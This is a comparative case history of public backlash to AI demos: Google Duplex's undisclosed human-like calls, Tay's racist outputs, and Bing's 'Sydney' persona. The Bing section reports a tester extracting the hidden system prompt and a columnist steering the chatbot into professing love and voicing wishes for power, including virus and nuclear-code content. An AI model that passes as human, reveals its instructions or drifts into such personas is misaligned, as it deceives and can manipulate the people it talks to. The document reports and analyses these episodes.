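# How public reactions to AI demos changed product rules, 2018–2026: a comparative case history

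## What counts as a demo, a public reaction and a commitment

On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played a recording of the company's voice assistant phoning a hair salon to book an appointment. The audience cheered. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the woman who took the call gave no sign of knowing she was talking to a machine. Two days later, after a good deal of public anger, Google promised that the service, called Duplex, would tell people they were dealing with a machine, according to Fortune (2018).

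Several AI launches have followed a similar course since then. A company demonstrates a system, people outside the company object, and within days the company changes the product or the rules around it. The products include chatbots with strong personalities, a synthetic voice that resembled a real person's, a PC feature that took screenshots, and tools that make images and video of real people. The disputes are better known than what followed, including whether the company kept its promises and whether other companies adopted the same rule.

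### Terms

A *demo* is a public showing of an AI capability that a company puts on to impress, whether on a stage, in a launch video or through a preview open to early users. A preview counts even though it has no performer. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023) note in *TECH*, a journal issue about technology demonstrations, that many demos now have no live event. Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E 2, for example, came with sample pictures and interactive demo pages on the web. In a preview, early users do much of the showing by posting what they got the system to do, so the company has less control over what the public sees.

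A *public reaction* is criticism that people outside the company make publicly (in posts, newspaper columns, open letters, or statements by unions or legislators) about what a product does to people. Complaints that it is slow or buggy do not count. After the Duplex demo, the entrepreneur Anil Dash wrote that dealings with technology must be based on informed consent and that Duplex failed this test by design (South Carolina Public Radio, 2018). Better speech synthesis would not have resolved his objection. Critics often speak for a *third party*, someone affected by a product they do not use, such as the person who picks up the phone or the stranger in a photograph.

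A *commitment* is a public statement by a company that its product will or will not do something from then on. Digital Trends quoted a Google spokeswoman saying of Duplex, "we'll make sure the system is appropriately identified". That is a commitment, though "appropriately" leaves some room for interpretation. A statement that the company values the discussion is not a commitment, because nothing the product does later could break it.

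A *reversal* is a change to a product or its rules that a company makes after the demo and against its original plan. Reversals and commitments usually occur together, but a company can pull a feature without saying whether it will return, or promise under pressure something it had already planned to do.

*Durability* is whether the company still kept a commitment months or years later, in the product and its successors. Successors count because companies often rename and replace AI products. If a new version ships without a rule the previous one had, the commitment has lapsed, even if the company never withdrew it.

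A *product norm* is a rule about how a kind of AI product should behave that companies, users or lawmakers come to expect every maker to follow. Unlike a commitment, which binds the company that made it, a norm exists once people hold a rival company to the rule even though that company never promised to follow it.

Many of the disputes are about whether something should be opt-in or opt-out by default. *Opt-in* means it happens only if the person agrees, and *opt-out* means it happens unless the person objects. A blank tip line on a restaurant bill is opt-in, because diners pay extra only if they choose to. A service charge that the restaurant removes on request is opt-out, because diners pay it unless they speak up. Even if the food is the same, the automatic charge will bring in money from more tables, because some diners never read the bill and others don't want to make a fuss.

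The person who would need to object to an AI product may not be using it. An opt-out for somebody's *likeness* (their recognisable face, body or voice) helps only people who know that the product exists and can depict them.

### What demos are for

In *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos* (1975), the AI pioneer Allen Newell told his colleagues that a demo can back up a claim about what a system does, explain how the system works, entertain visitors, and teach them the basics of the field. It can also "strut", by which he meant convey the quality and style of the research group. He thought strutting was rarely the focus but almost always in the background. He advised that demos should work, and that researchers should make them "safe" by running a saved, frozen copy of the program with no last-minute additions. He accepted that there were legitimate pressures to fake parts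 of a demo, but asked that the demo itself disclose any fakery. He also warned that a canned set-piece "probably conceals as much as it reveals".

Newell's definition of a demo includes a visitor, a scientist who explains, and an experimental system. He expected the visitor to argue back, if only silently, since every point provokes an attempt at a counterpoint. But his definition leaves out anyone the system acts on. That was a fair description of demos in a research laboratory in 1975, because the programs had little effect on anybody outside the room. It no longer fits when the system being demonstrated phones a salon.

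Sociologists began studying demos through the history of science. Perriam's doctoral thesis, *Theatres of Failure* (2018), traces demonstrations from Robert Boyle, who showed his air pump to gentlemen scholars in seventeenth-century London, to Louis Pasteur, whose public trial of an anthrax vaccine Bruno Latour described as a "theatre of proof". These events were meant to convince the audience that something was true. Wally Smith, who studied software sales demonstrations, proposed "theatre of use" for events that show the audience how a product might fit into its own work. Smith borrowed an example from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which a salesman vacuums a householder's carpet and both understand that he is showing how somebody would clean the floor, not really cleaning it. A software demo similarly presents a tidier copy of reality.

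That arrangement depends on everyone present knowing that it is a demonstration, as the salesman's householder does. As far as the recording showed, the woman at the salon thought she was taking an ordinary booking, so she took part in the demo without knowing it.

Most of the work of preparing a demo is choosing what to show. Perriam also describes the research of Catelijne Coopmans, who joined a company selling medical imaging software and took part in its conference demonstrations. The staff told likely buyers more than they told competitors, and they adjusted demos to hide features that did not exist yet or did not work well enough. Ladner gives a better-known example in *The Problem with Product Demos*. For Steve Jobs's first public showing of the iPhone, the engineers hard-coded the signal-strength bars because the real signal was unreliable. Ladner complains that teams who know they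 must put on a show design for the moment when the audience gasps and neglect the dull problems that make up most of everyday use.

In these examples the company hides a weakness it knows about, but a demo can also leave people out without anyone intending it. The French sociologist Claude Rosental, in a chapter for Eckel and colleagues, describes a one-day technology summit in Jerusalem in 2020 with more than 23,000 registered participants. Demos were useful to nearly everyone there: entrepreneurs used them to find backers, investors used them to choose between start-ups, politicians liked to be seen near them, and journalists got pictures. At a session called "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow", one founder presented software that turns an ordinary Wi-Fi box into a radar. It could locate a person in a home, count the people in a room and tell a human from an animal. The presentation lasted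 10 minutes and 50 seconds, and the demo took up a little over three minutes of it. In the demo, the system detected an old man's fall and called his family and the emergency services.

The same radar would presumably detect a lodger or a guest who had never heard of it. An audience watching a rescue has little reason to think of these people, and they are not in the hall to object. This is the sociology's most useful point for understanding the AI cases. A company stages a demo to show what works, and it builds the scene around the person the product helps. The people most likely to object are often missing from the scene, and the company may first hear from them after the video is out.

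Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos*, followed the making of two demos, one at the MIT Media Lab and one at a Silicon Valley software firm. He treats demos as a way of making promises, somewhere between theatre, an advertisement and a film teaser, and stresses how much organisation and collective effort the promises take. A company that backs down within a week is therefore giving up part of something it has just worked hard to announce.

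Some demos do target a worried public, and they show how little control the demonstrator has over what people conclude. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a diesel train at a hundred miles per hour into a container for spent nuclear fuel, to prove that such containers were safe to move by rail. Millions saw the crash live or on the news, and the board's chairman told the cameras that anyone it did not convince would not be convinced by anything (Collins and Pinch 2002, *Crash!*). In *The Golem at Large*, which includes that chapter, Collins and Pinch argue that the test settled less than it seemed to. They use the term "evidential context" for the way the same result can look good or bad depending on the problem people bring to it.

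Duplex is a good example of this. The developers in the hall wanted to know whether a machine could handle a phone call, and they took the salon worker's not realizing she was talking to one as proof that it could. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Fortune quoted, objected to the call because the worker didn't know. No technical improvement could have resolved this disagreement, because a more convincing call would have looked worse to Tufekci.

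Perriam studies how organisations deal with audiences that respond. The phrase "theatre of failure" comes from Francisca Grommé's study of a Dutch bus station that tried out microphones meant to detect aggression. The system raised so many false alarms that control-room staff tinkered with it to quieten or disable it, which showed the installers that the trial had failed. Perriam then spent time with the social media team at Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. Its manager had started in the 1980s by reading commuters' private letters asking for refunds. By 2016 his team was answering complaints publicly on Twitter. Perriam argues that such complaints have two audiences, the people who can fix the problem and a "collateral audience" of onlookers in front of whom they have to look competent. This may partly explain why AI companies have reversed course within days,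 since Google could not leave a thread that thousands of people were reading unanswered for as long as a letter.

### Five questions

The same questions apply to every case:

1. What did the company show?
2. Who objected, and to what?
3. What changed, and after how many days?
4. Had the company already planned the change?
5. What stood in December 2026?

A demo can differ from the product, so exactly what the public saw matters. Google, for example, described what it had shown of Duplex as "an early technology demo". It also matters whether the critics were users, third parties, or people with a professional stake, such as actors and security researchers, because a change that satisfies one group, like a new setting for users, may do nothing for another.

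Days are counted from the demo to the company's public announcement of a change. For Duplex, that was two days. The changed product may arrive weeks or months after the announcement, or differ from what was announced, so the date on which users got the change is also worth recording.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the company had already planned the change. Companies have a reason to present a concession as something they always intended, as Google did when it said it had stressed transparency in Duplex "from the beginning". Critics have a reason to claim every change as a victory. The best evidence is whatever the company had put on record before the demo, such as a launch post, a help page or the default settings in a test version. Where those records are vague, the answer is uncertain.

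The end point for every case is December 2026, more than eight years after the Duplex demo but only five months after the latest episodes, in July 2026. A promise kept since July has been tested far less than one that has lasted since 2018 through changes of product, staff and strategy.

### The choice of cases

This set is biased because it consists of famous cases, which are mostly reversals. When a company backs down after a launch draws anger, the press covers both the anger and the reversal, and later accounts of the reversal repeat the story of the anger. If the company carries on instead, the press covers only the anger, and the story fades.

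Missing cases can greatly distort how often public criticism appears to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred AI launches drew serious public criticism and ten were reversed, a true rate of 10%. A collector who finds all ten reversals but only two of the ninety launches that went ahead will count ten successes in twelve and conclude that outcry works more than 80% of the time. Correcting that figure requires a count of all the criticized launches that went ahead, and nobody keeps one. The cases therefore cannot show how often public anger changes a product.

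These cases are also weak evidence that public anger caused the changes. Companies often alter products after launch, and a search for controversies misses the changes nobody demanded. The dates and the record of what the company had planned help in judging individual cases, but they do not test whether public anger generally leads to changes.

Fast reversals are over-represented too, because a reversal within a week is a single event with a headline, while a change made in pieces over a year is hard to recognise as one change. The objections that became famous also tended to come from people who already had an audience, as Tufekci and Dash did. Third parties with the same grievance but no followers will mostly have left no record.

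Collins and Pinch faced a similar problem. They wrote only about disputed science and technology, and they concede that this sample is statistically unrepresentative, since most science and technology is undisputed. They defend the choice because a dispute shows knowledge while people are still making it. Disputes over product rules are useful in a similar way. A company under criticism has to say publicly what its product may and may not do, which it might otherwise never have written down, and outsiders can then check the product against that statement. This is a good reason to study reversals closely, but doing so still leaves out the launches that went ahead.

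As a partial counterweight, the set includes one case where change was slow and incomplete. In 2026, public outcry over image editing in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led to action from regulators. The set includes no launch that drew anger and then continued unchanged.

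## Google Duplex, 2018: a calling machine that says what it is

Duplex is the oldest of these cases, so it has the longest record for checking whether a promise was kept. On 8 May 2018 Sundar Pichai played the salon call, in which a synthetic woman's voice booked a haircut "for a client", and then a second recording, in which a synthetic man's voice phoned a restaurant about a table for four. Both voices hesitated as people do and said "um". When the salon worker asked for a second to look, the caller answered "mm-hmm", and the developers in the hall laughed. Pichai argued that the service was useful because 60% of small businesses had no automated reservation system, so customers had to phone them, according to Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*. In another recording Google released, the person who answered said "What's up, man?" and called the machine "sir",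 according to the NZ Herald.

### How the system worked

On the day of the demo, Google published an engineering post, *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018). It describes a system for three kinds of call: restaurant bookings, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. Google deliberately kept the system narrow so that engineers could thoroughly explore the range of likely questions in advance. Duplex could not hold a general conversation.

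During a call, speech recognition software turned the worker's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step while keeping a running memory of it, wrote a reply based on that text, features of the audio, the conversation so far and details of the task, such as the service the customer wanted. Speech synthesis software then read the reply aloud. The earlier conversation mattered because a phrase like "OK for 4" could mean four o'clock or four people. Google had trained the network on anonymised phone conversations.

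Duplex inserted "ums" where it joined very different units of sound or needed a pause, which signalled to the listener that it was still processing. Leviathan and Matias reported that people in user studies found conversations with these hesitations more familiar and natural. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so in extreme cases Duplex skipped its main network and used a rougher method, which let it respond within a tenth of a second, usually with a more hesitant reply. After a complicated sentence, it sometimes waited longer than it had to, because a fast answer sounded wrong.

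If the system detected a task it could not finish, it signalled a human operator, who took over. Operators also supervised its calls while it was learning a new kind of task. The engineering post explained this, but Pichai's presentation did not mention human help.

### The objection and Google's reply

*Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes Zeynep Tufekci's complaint that the Assistant was "pretending to be human not only without disclosing that it's a bot". She counted the filler sounds as a further deception. Other critics called the fillers "deception by design", Speech Technology noted. The engineers' explanation does not really answer this objection. Listeners take "um" to mean that the caller is thinking only because they know the habit from people.

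Critics differed on the remedy. Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a story carried by the NZ Herald that Google should at least consider notifying people that they were interacting with an AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson proposed a lower minimum, that a bot should answer truthfully when asked whether it is one. He also suggested a stricter rule that bots have a recognisable style of voice. In an interview the day after the demo, Scott Huffman, an executive on the Google Assistant team, rejected an obviously robotic voice, saying "People will probably hang up" (Bloomberg, *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment*, 2018).

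TechRadar's *Relax* (2018) printed Google's 10 May statement in full. In it, Google promised to identify the system and said, "We are designing this feature with disclosure built-in." BuzzFeed News sought details for *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, but Google did not elaborate on how the disclosure would work.

Google showed how Duplex would identify itself on 26 June, 49 days after the demo, when it invited journalists to try the system at a hummus restaurant in Mountain View, California. Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, reported two openings. One began, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." In the other, the caller identified itself as the Google Assistant and said that "this automated call will be recorded". An Associated Press reporter, playing a restaurant employee, objected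 to the recording. Duplex offered to call back on an unrecorded line, and within minutes a human operator rang, finished the booking and said that Google would stop sending Duplex calls to the restaurant. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, said he was "deeply encouraged" by the upfront disclosure.

The same day, Google said Duplex completed four in five tasks without human help. Another reporter told Duplex that the date it requested was full and asked whether the party could come the next day. Duplex could not handle the change and quickly transferred the call to an operator, according to The Mercury News' *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations* (2018).

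A promotional video that month used a weaker disclosure. Android Police (2018) reported that the call in it starts "Hi. I'm the Google Assistant calling", which identifies the caller as software only to listeners who already know the product. The caller in the video still said "um".

### Had Google already planned to disclose?

At a staff meeting on 17 May, Google executives said the Duplex team had been thinking about disclosure and ethics long before the demo, according to people familiar with the discussion who spoke to Bloomberg for *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*. Some remarks from before the 10 May statement support this account. After the keynote, Google staff told The Verge they believed the company had a duty to tell people when they might be talking to software. Yossi Matias, the vice president who co-wrote the engineering post, told CNET that the system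 would "likely" tell people. In his Bloomberg interview, Huffman suggested the line "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client."

Google's engineering post, published on the day of the demo, used the word "transparency" but explained it as being "clear about the intent of the call so businesses understand the context". This did not commit Google to disclosing that the caller was a machine. In the salon recording, the caller made clear that it wanted a haircut appointment but did not say it was a machine. The post added that Google would be "experimenting with the right approach" over the coming months. Nobody promised disclosure on stage, and the demo included no example of it. Several employees told Bloomberg during the conference that Google was still debating how human to make the technology.

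Most likely, Google's staff had discussed disclosure and leaned towards it without deciding, and the criticism moved the company from "likely" to a public promise within two days. All the evidence of earlier intentions comes from Google employees speaking after the demo, when they had a reason to claim them. But the Verge and CNET remarks came quickly and were tentative, which makes them more believable than the account executives gave staff nine days after the demo. If the team had already settled on an announcement, it is hard to see why none of the recordings included one.

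Google would have had to say something at the start of many calls even without the criticism, because it wanted to record them. Bloomberg pointed out that California, Washington, Florida and Massachusetts are among the states that prohibit recording a phone conversation without the consent of both parties. But a recording notice does not tell anyone that the caller is a machine, so critics can plausibly claim credit for that disclosure.

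### Were the recordings edited?

Pichai introduced the salon recording as the Assistant "actually calling a real salon". Axios reporters doubted it. For *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018), they phoned more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name when it answered. Neither business in Google's recordings did. The recordings also had no sound of hair dryers or clattering plates, and neither worker asked for the customer's phone number. Axios offered to promise in writing to keep the businesses' names private, but Google still declined to give them and did not answer when Axios asked whether it had edited the calls.

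One of Bloomberg's sources later said that Google had edited some of the recordings to protect the businesses' identities. That would explain the missing names but not the missing phone numbers. Outsiders then traced one restaurant from a photograph in the engineering post, which shows two Duplex team members eating a meal the system had booked. SlashGear's *New Google Duplex Details Keep Sneaking Out* (2018) credits the blog Daring Fireball with identifying it as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, near Google's headquarters. The photograph is decent evidence that the system had called a real restaurant, but not that it had called a real salon.

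Google may also have edited out an announcement that the worker heard. SlashGear supposed that Google had cut a notice about recording, since California law would have required one. Google is much less likely to have cut a disclosure that the caller was a machine. Revealing such a cut would have answered Tufekci at once, and Google's 10 May statement doesn't mention one.

Reporters who took calls from the system in June confirmed that it could work, but their calls could not show whether the stage recordings were representative. Google may have had an innocent reason for making cuts to the recordings, but it did not follow Newell's rule that a demo should disclose what is faked.

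### The incentive to keep quiet

Huffman's worry about people hanging up came from experience. In June he played reporters an early prototype with a computerised, British-accented male voice that filled an awkward silence with a misplaced "Hello". He said that people hung up on it, and that the team's success rate rose each time they made the voice more natural. This is evidence about how the voice sounds, not about how people react when told that a human-sounding voice is a machine.

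*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that measured how disclosure affects sales. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher. The calls were highly structured, so bots and people said much the same things. Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When bots disclosed this before the conversation began, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

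Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were also curt, and their calls were much shorter. They rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although undisclosed bots had been able to sell. Luo and colleagues attributed the effect to prejudice against machines. It was smaller when customers had previous experience with AI and when the bot identified itself late in the call.

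The 79.7% figure should not be applied to Duplex, because the experiment tested sales calls, which consumers have good reason to end early, whereas a restaurant that hangs up on Duplex may lose a booking. The experiment also took place when few people had spoken to a capable voice bot. Still, the result shows why a company might not volunteer that its caller is a bot, and why disclosing it late is a tempting compromise. But a bot that identifies itself only at the end leaves the other person unaware for most of the conversation that they are talking to a machine, which is what Tufekci and the others objected to.

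### What the callers have said since

Google's wording became firmer at launch. When announcing the Pixel 3 phone in October 2018, vice president Mario Queiroz wrote that Google would tell businesses "that they're speaking to an automated system", as NDTV (2018) reported. He also promised that businesses could opt out of receiving calls. The service began in Atlanta, New York, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

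The first calls did not all match that promise. VentureBeat filmed one arriving at Cafe Prague in San Francisco that opened, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded", with no mention of automation. Android Authority also described a launch call in which the caller named Google and mentioned the recording. Human operators placed some of the calls, and if one of them rang Cafe Prague, the opening was accurate. If the software placed that call, Google had broken its commitment within weeks of repeating it.

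Because Google also used human callers, people could mistake a person for a machine, a confusion nobody had complained about in May 2018. Reporters spent several days testing the service for The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). At a Thai restaurant in Albany, California, the caller ID read "Google Assistant" and the caller had an Irish accent. Asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and truthfully said no, as he worked in a call centre. Human callers made three of the four bookings the reporters secured.

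Google told the newspaper that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a human and that a human stepped in on about 15% of the rest, so people took part in roughly 36% of calls. Google said it was being cautious out of respect for businesses, and used people when, for example, it was unsure whether a place took reservations. In the one fully automated booking, the caller introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, as Google had promised. Even so, the manager, Jin Park, said afterwards that it was "like a real person talking".

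Duplex later made more than a million bookings, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*. Google also used automated calls to check business hours during the pandemic. Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, which teaches business owners to recognise genuine calls, gives sample scripts in which the caller says "I'm an automated service" or "This is an automated service from Google". TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reports that in July 2025 Google Search gained a feature that calls several local businesses to compare prices, and that each call begins by announcing that it comes from an automated Google system on behalf of a user.

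Businesses remain opted in to the calls by default. According to Google's help page for businesses, they can stop the calls by asking during one or by changing a setting, and Google records the calls and limits repeat calls for the same information. Google (2025) gives customers step-by-step instructions for its stock-checking calls but does not cover what the shop assistant will hear.

The largest expansion came in November 2026. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) announced that Tasks, a mode in which Google's Gemini assistant does chores, was now free in six countries. In his example, Gemini rang the two nearest car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. It disclosed immediately that it was an AI, according to Newsroom America's summary of the post, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*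 (2026). This is Google's own account of a call that went well. But the company now includes the disclosure in its promotion, whereas Meyer complained in 2018 that it had shown off the technical advance and left the disclosure out.

Tasks is a direct successor to Duplex. Matias and Leviathan, who wrote the 2018 engineering post, explained with a colleague on Google's research blog that Tasks has the Duplex technology built into it. So the disclosure commitment has lasted more than eight years and several changes of product, and the later cases are all too recent to have lasted as long. The record is weakest in the autumn of 2018.

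Disclosure did not answer every objection. Madeline Lamo, a researcher at the University of Washington, warned in the NZ Herald's report that ordinary customers could now make robocalls, and imagined someone booking fifty tables to resell them. Google set separate limits on that kind of abuse, such as one cancellation per restaurant per day. An assistant that phones two dealerships to book one appointment still takes up staff time at the dealership it doesn't choose.

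Meta's experience in 2026 suggests that the commercial pressure Huffman described persists. Businesses began hanging up when they realised they were talking to Meta's Muse assistant, and the company tried human contractors instead, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Internal posts seen by Reuters showed that contractors quietly placed some of the calls, and staff raised privacy concerns (Stanciuc (2026), *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). One internal commenter, quoted by Koebler (2026) in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, predicted "so much negative PR", fearing the public would think Meta's AI was not good enough, whereas Google got into trouble in 2018 because its AI seemed too good.

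### Laws on disclosure

Legal scholars wanted such rules before Google unveiled Duplex. In 2017 Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, called for "Blade Runner" laws to stop companies from deploying machines that pass as people. American robocall rules already required automated callers to identify the business or person behind the call, which is different from saying that the caller is a machine. A Google official said Duplex differed from robocalls because it did not sell anything.

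California passed a bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, in 2018, but the bill was already before the legislature when Pichai presented the demo. The law took effect on 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California only if the intent is both to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

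The law barely applies to Duplex. It defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public website or application, which excludes ordinary phone calls. Even without that limit, the salon call would probably have been lawful, because the caller asked for a haircut appointment and said nothing false about it.

The European Union's AI Act is much broader. Under Article 50(1), providers (the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name) must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This covers phone calls, whatever the company's intentions. The rule does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Article 50(5) requires clear disclosure no later than the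 first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that reduced the loss of sales in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and breaking them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jin Park's reaction suggests that the exception for obvious cases would not cover a voice like Duplex's. Opening a call with "I'm the Google Assistant" might be borderline, since only people who recognise the brand name would know they were talking to a machine.

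None of the six countries in Google's November announcement is in the EU. Neither Article 50 nor the California statute requires Gemini to say it is an AI when it calls a car dealership in the United States. Disclosure on those calls still depends largely on Google's 2018 promise.

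## Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023: limits on conversation length

### Tay, 2016

Two years before the Duplex demo, on 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman. The company had to withdraw it within a day. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning, which meant that it learned new things to say from the people who talked to it.

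Some users fed Tay abuse. Within hours it was parroting racist and political remarks and then composing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It used the N-word and called feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised and said the tweets did not reflect how Microsoft had designed Tay.

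Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalyst. Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that the company was convinced AI would matter enormously, so it "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. By the time the article appeared, a second Microsoft chatbot had also insulted people.

### The first week of the new Bing

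On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot at an event at its headquarters. The chatbot ran on technology from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. A limited group could test it immediately, and everyone else could try sample queries and join a waitlist. In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) described its AI systems as "responsible by design" and said it wanted critical feedback from the real world.

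Two days later the chatbot's hidden instructions were public. A tester named Kevin Liu had gotten Bing to print the text that a chatbot's maker usually places ahead of every conversation to tell the system how to behave. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the instructions on his blog. They called the chatbot Sydney, required it to introduce itself as Bing and not disclose the name Sydney, and described the rules as "confidential and permanent", but anyone with access could now ask about the name.

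Testers also began posting their arguments with Bing. On 12 February one asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film would not open until 16 December 2022, then correctly gave the current date as February 2023. Willison collected this exchange with others. By 14 February users were calling the chatbot "unhinged", as Pringle (2023) reported in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. Bing compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. O'Brien knew that the software could not think or feel, but its hostility still unsettled him.

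The best-known conversation took place that same evening, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. The newspaper published his column and the transcript on 16 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described two *personas*, meaning the consistent character, tone and apparent feelings a chatbot presents. One resembled a cheerful but erratic reference librarian. The other, Sydney, appeared when he steered a long conversation towards personal subjects.

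In the transcript, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose first asked Bing about its rules, its wishes and what stressed it. He then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people repress, and asked the bot to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing first wrote that what followed was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When a later reply mentioned engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, a safety filter appeared to delete it.

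After about an hour, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. When he said he was happily married, it disagreed. He asked for help buying a garden rake, and it gave him advice with links, then returned to the subject of love. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system on purpose and that most people would never use it this way. But he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He worried more that they would learn to influence people and persuade them to do harm.

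### Why long conversations drift

A language model writes by predicting, a piece at a time, which words are likely to follow the text it is given. In a chatbot, that text starts with the maker's hidden instructions and continues with everything the user and the chatbot have written so far. Bing also added search results. The software feeds the accumulated text back into the model for each new reply. Training gives the model general habits, such as politeness, but this text is its only information about the current chat.

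The conversation therefore works as instructions to the model, whether or not the user intends it to. Roose's chat had become a dialogue in which a machine confides its forbidden wishes to a sympathetic listener, and the most likely continuation was more confiding. He guessed that the model might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions had made an unhinged reply more likely. Both could be true. The chatbot's own words also become part of the record, so one declaration of love makes a second more likely. A question about rakes produces an answer about rakes, but the pages of romance remain in the record and can still affect later replies.

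A long chat can weaken a chatbot's hidden instructions because they stay the same size while the rest of the text grows. If the instructions were 600 words long and each exchange added 150, they would make up 44% of the text after five exchanges and about 7% after fifty. A word's influence doesn't depend only on its share of the text, since developers can train a model to give its instructions extra weight. But the shrinking share helps explain how rules that hold at the start of a chat can fail two hours later.

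Microsoft gave two reasons of its own. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, producing a style the company had not intended. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes the confusion more precisely, saying the system sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions. Scott told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but said that teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality.

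Tay learned from the public and carried what it learned into its next conversation, whereas Bing's drift ended when the user started a new chat, because the new chat had an empty record. Microsoft could therefore reduce the drift overnight by limiting conversation length, without retraining anything. The limit could not prevent faults that appeared early in a chat, such as the false claim about *Avatar* in Bing's second reply.

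### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft responded in a series of blog posts. The first, *The new Bing & Edge* of 15 February, was mostly positive and reported that testers had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft thought it might need a tool for clearing the conversation and starting again, and said most testers would not run into the problem.

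Microsoft also wrote in the post that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chat for social entertainment and for general discovery of the world. It presented this as good news, a case of new technology "finding product-market-fit". People often quote "didn't fully envision" as an admission, but the phrase refers to these uses and not to the hostile replies, which Microsoft describes in the next paragraph as a side effect of long sessions.

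On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, starting immediately. A turn was one question plus Bing's reply. After five turns, Bing prompted the user to begin a new topic, and the software cleared the record of the conversation. Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

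The second figure does little to support a cap of five. *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy* (Ars Technica, 2023) reports a more useful one from a Microsoft spokesperson, that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. At least about one session in ten would therefore have hit the new cap, even if Microsoft was counting the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. The company had also said that the trouble began at around 15 questions, three times the limit it set. The cap left a wide safety margin but affected a sizeable minority of testers, although Microsoft's statement implied that hardly anyone would notice.

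Microsoft probably did not plan the cap before the launch. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* noted that the chatbot started with no limits, and two days before the cap the company was proposing only a reset tool. Scott told Roose on 15 February that Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation length. This was before Roose's column appeared, but Scott had already heard what was in it. The column may have sped up a decision that a week of screenshots had already made likely.

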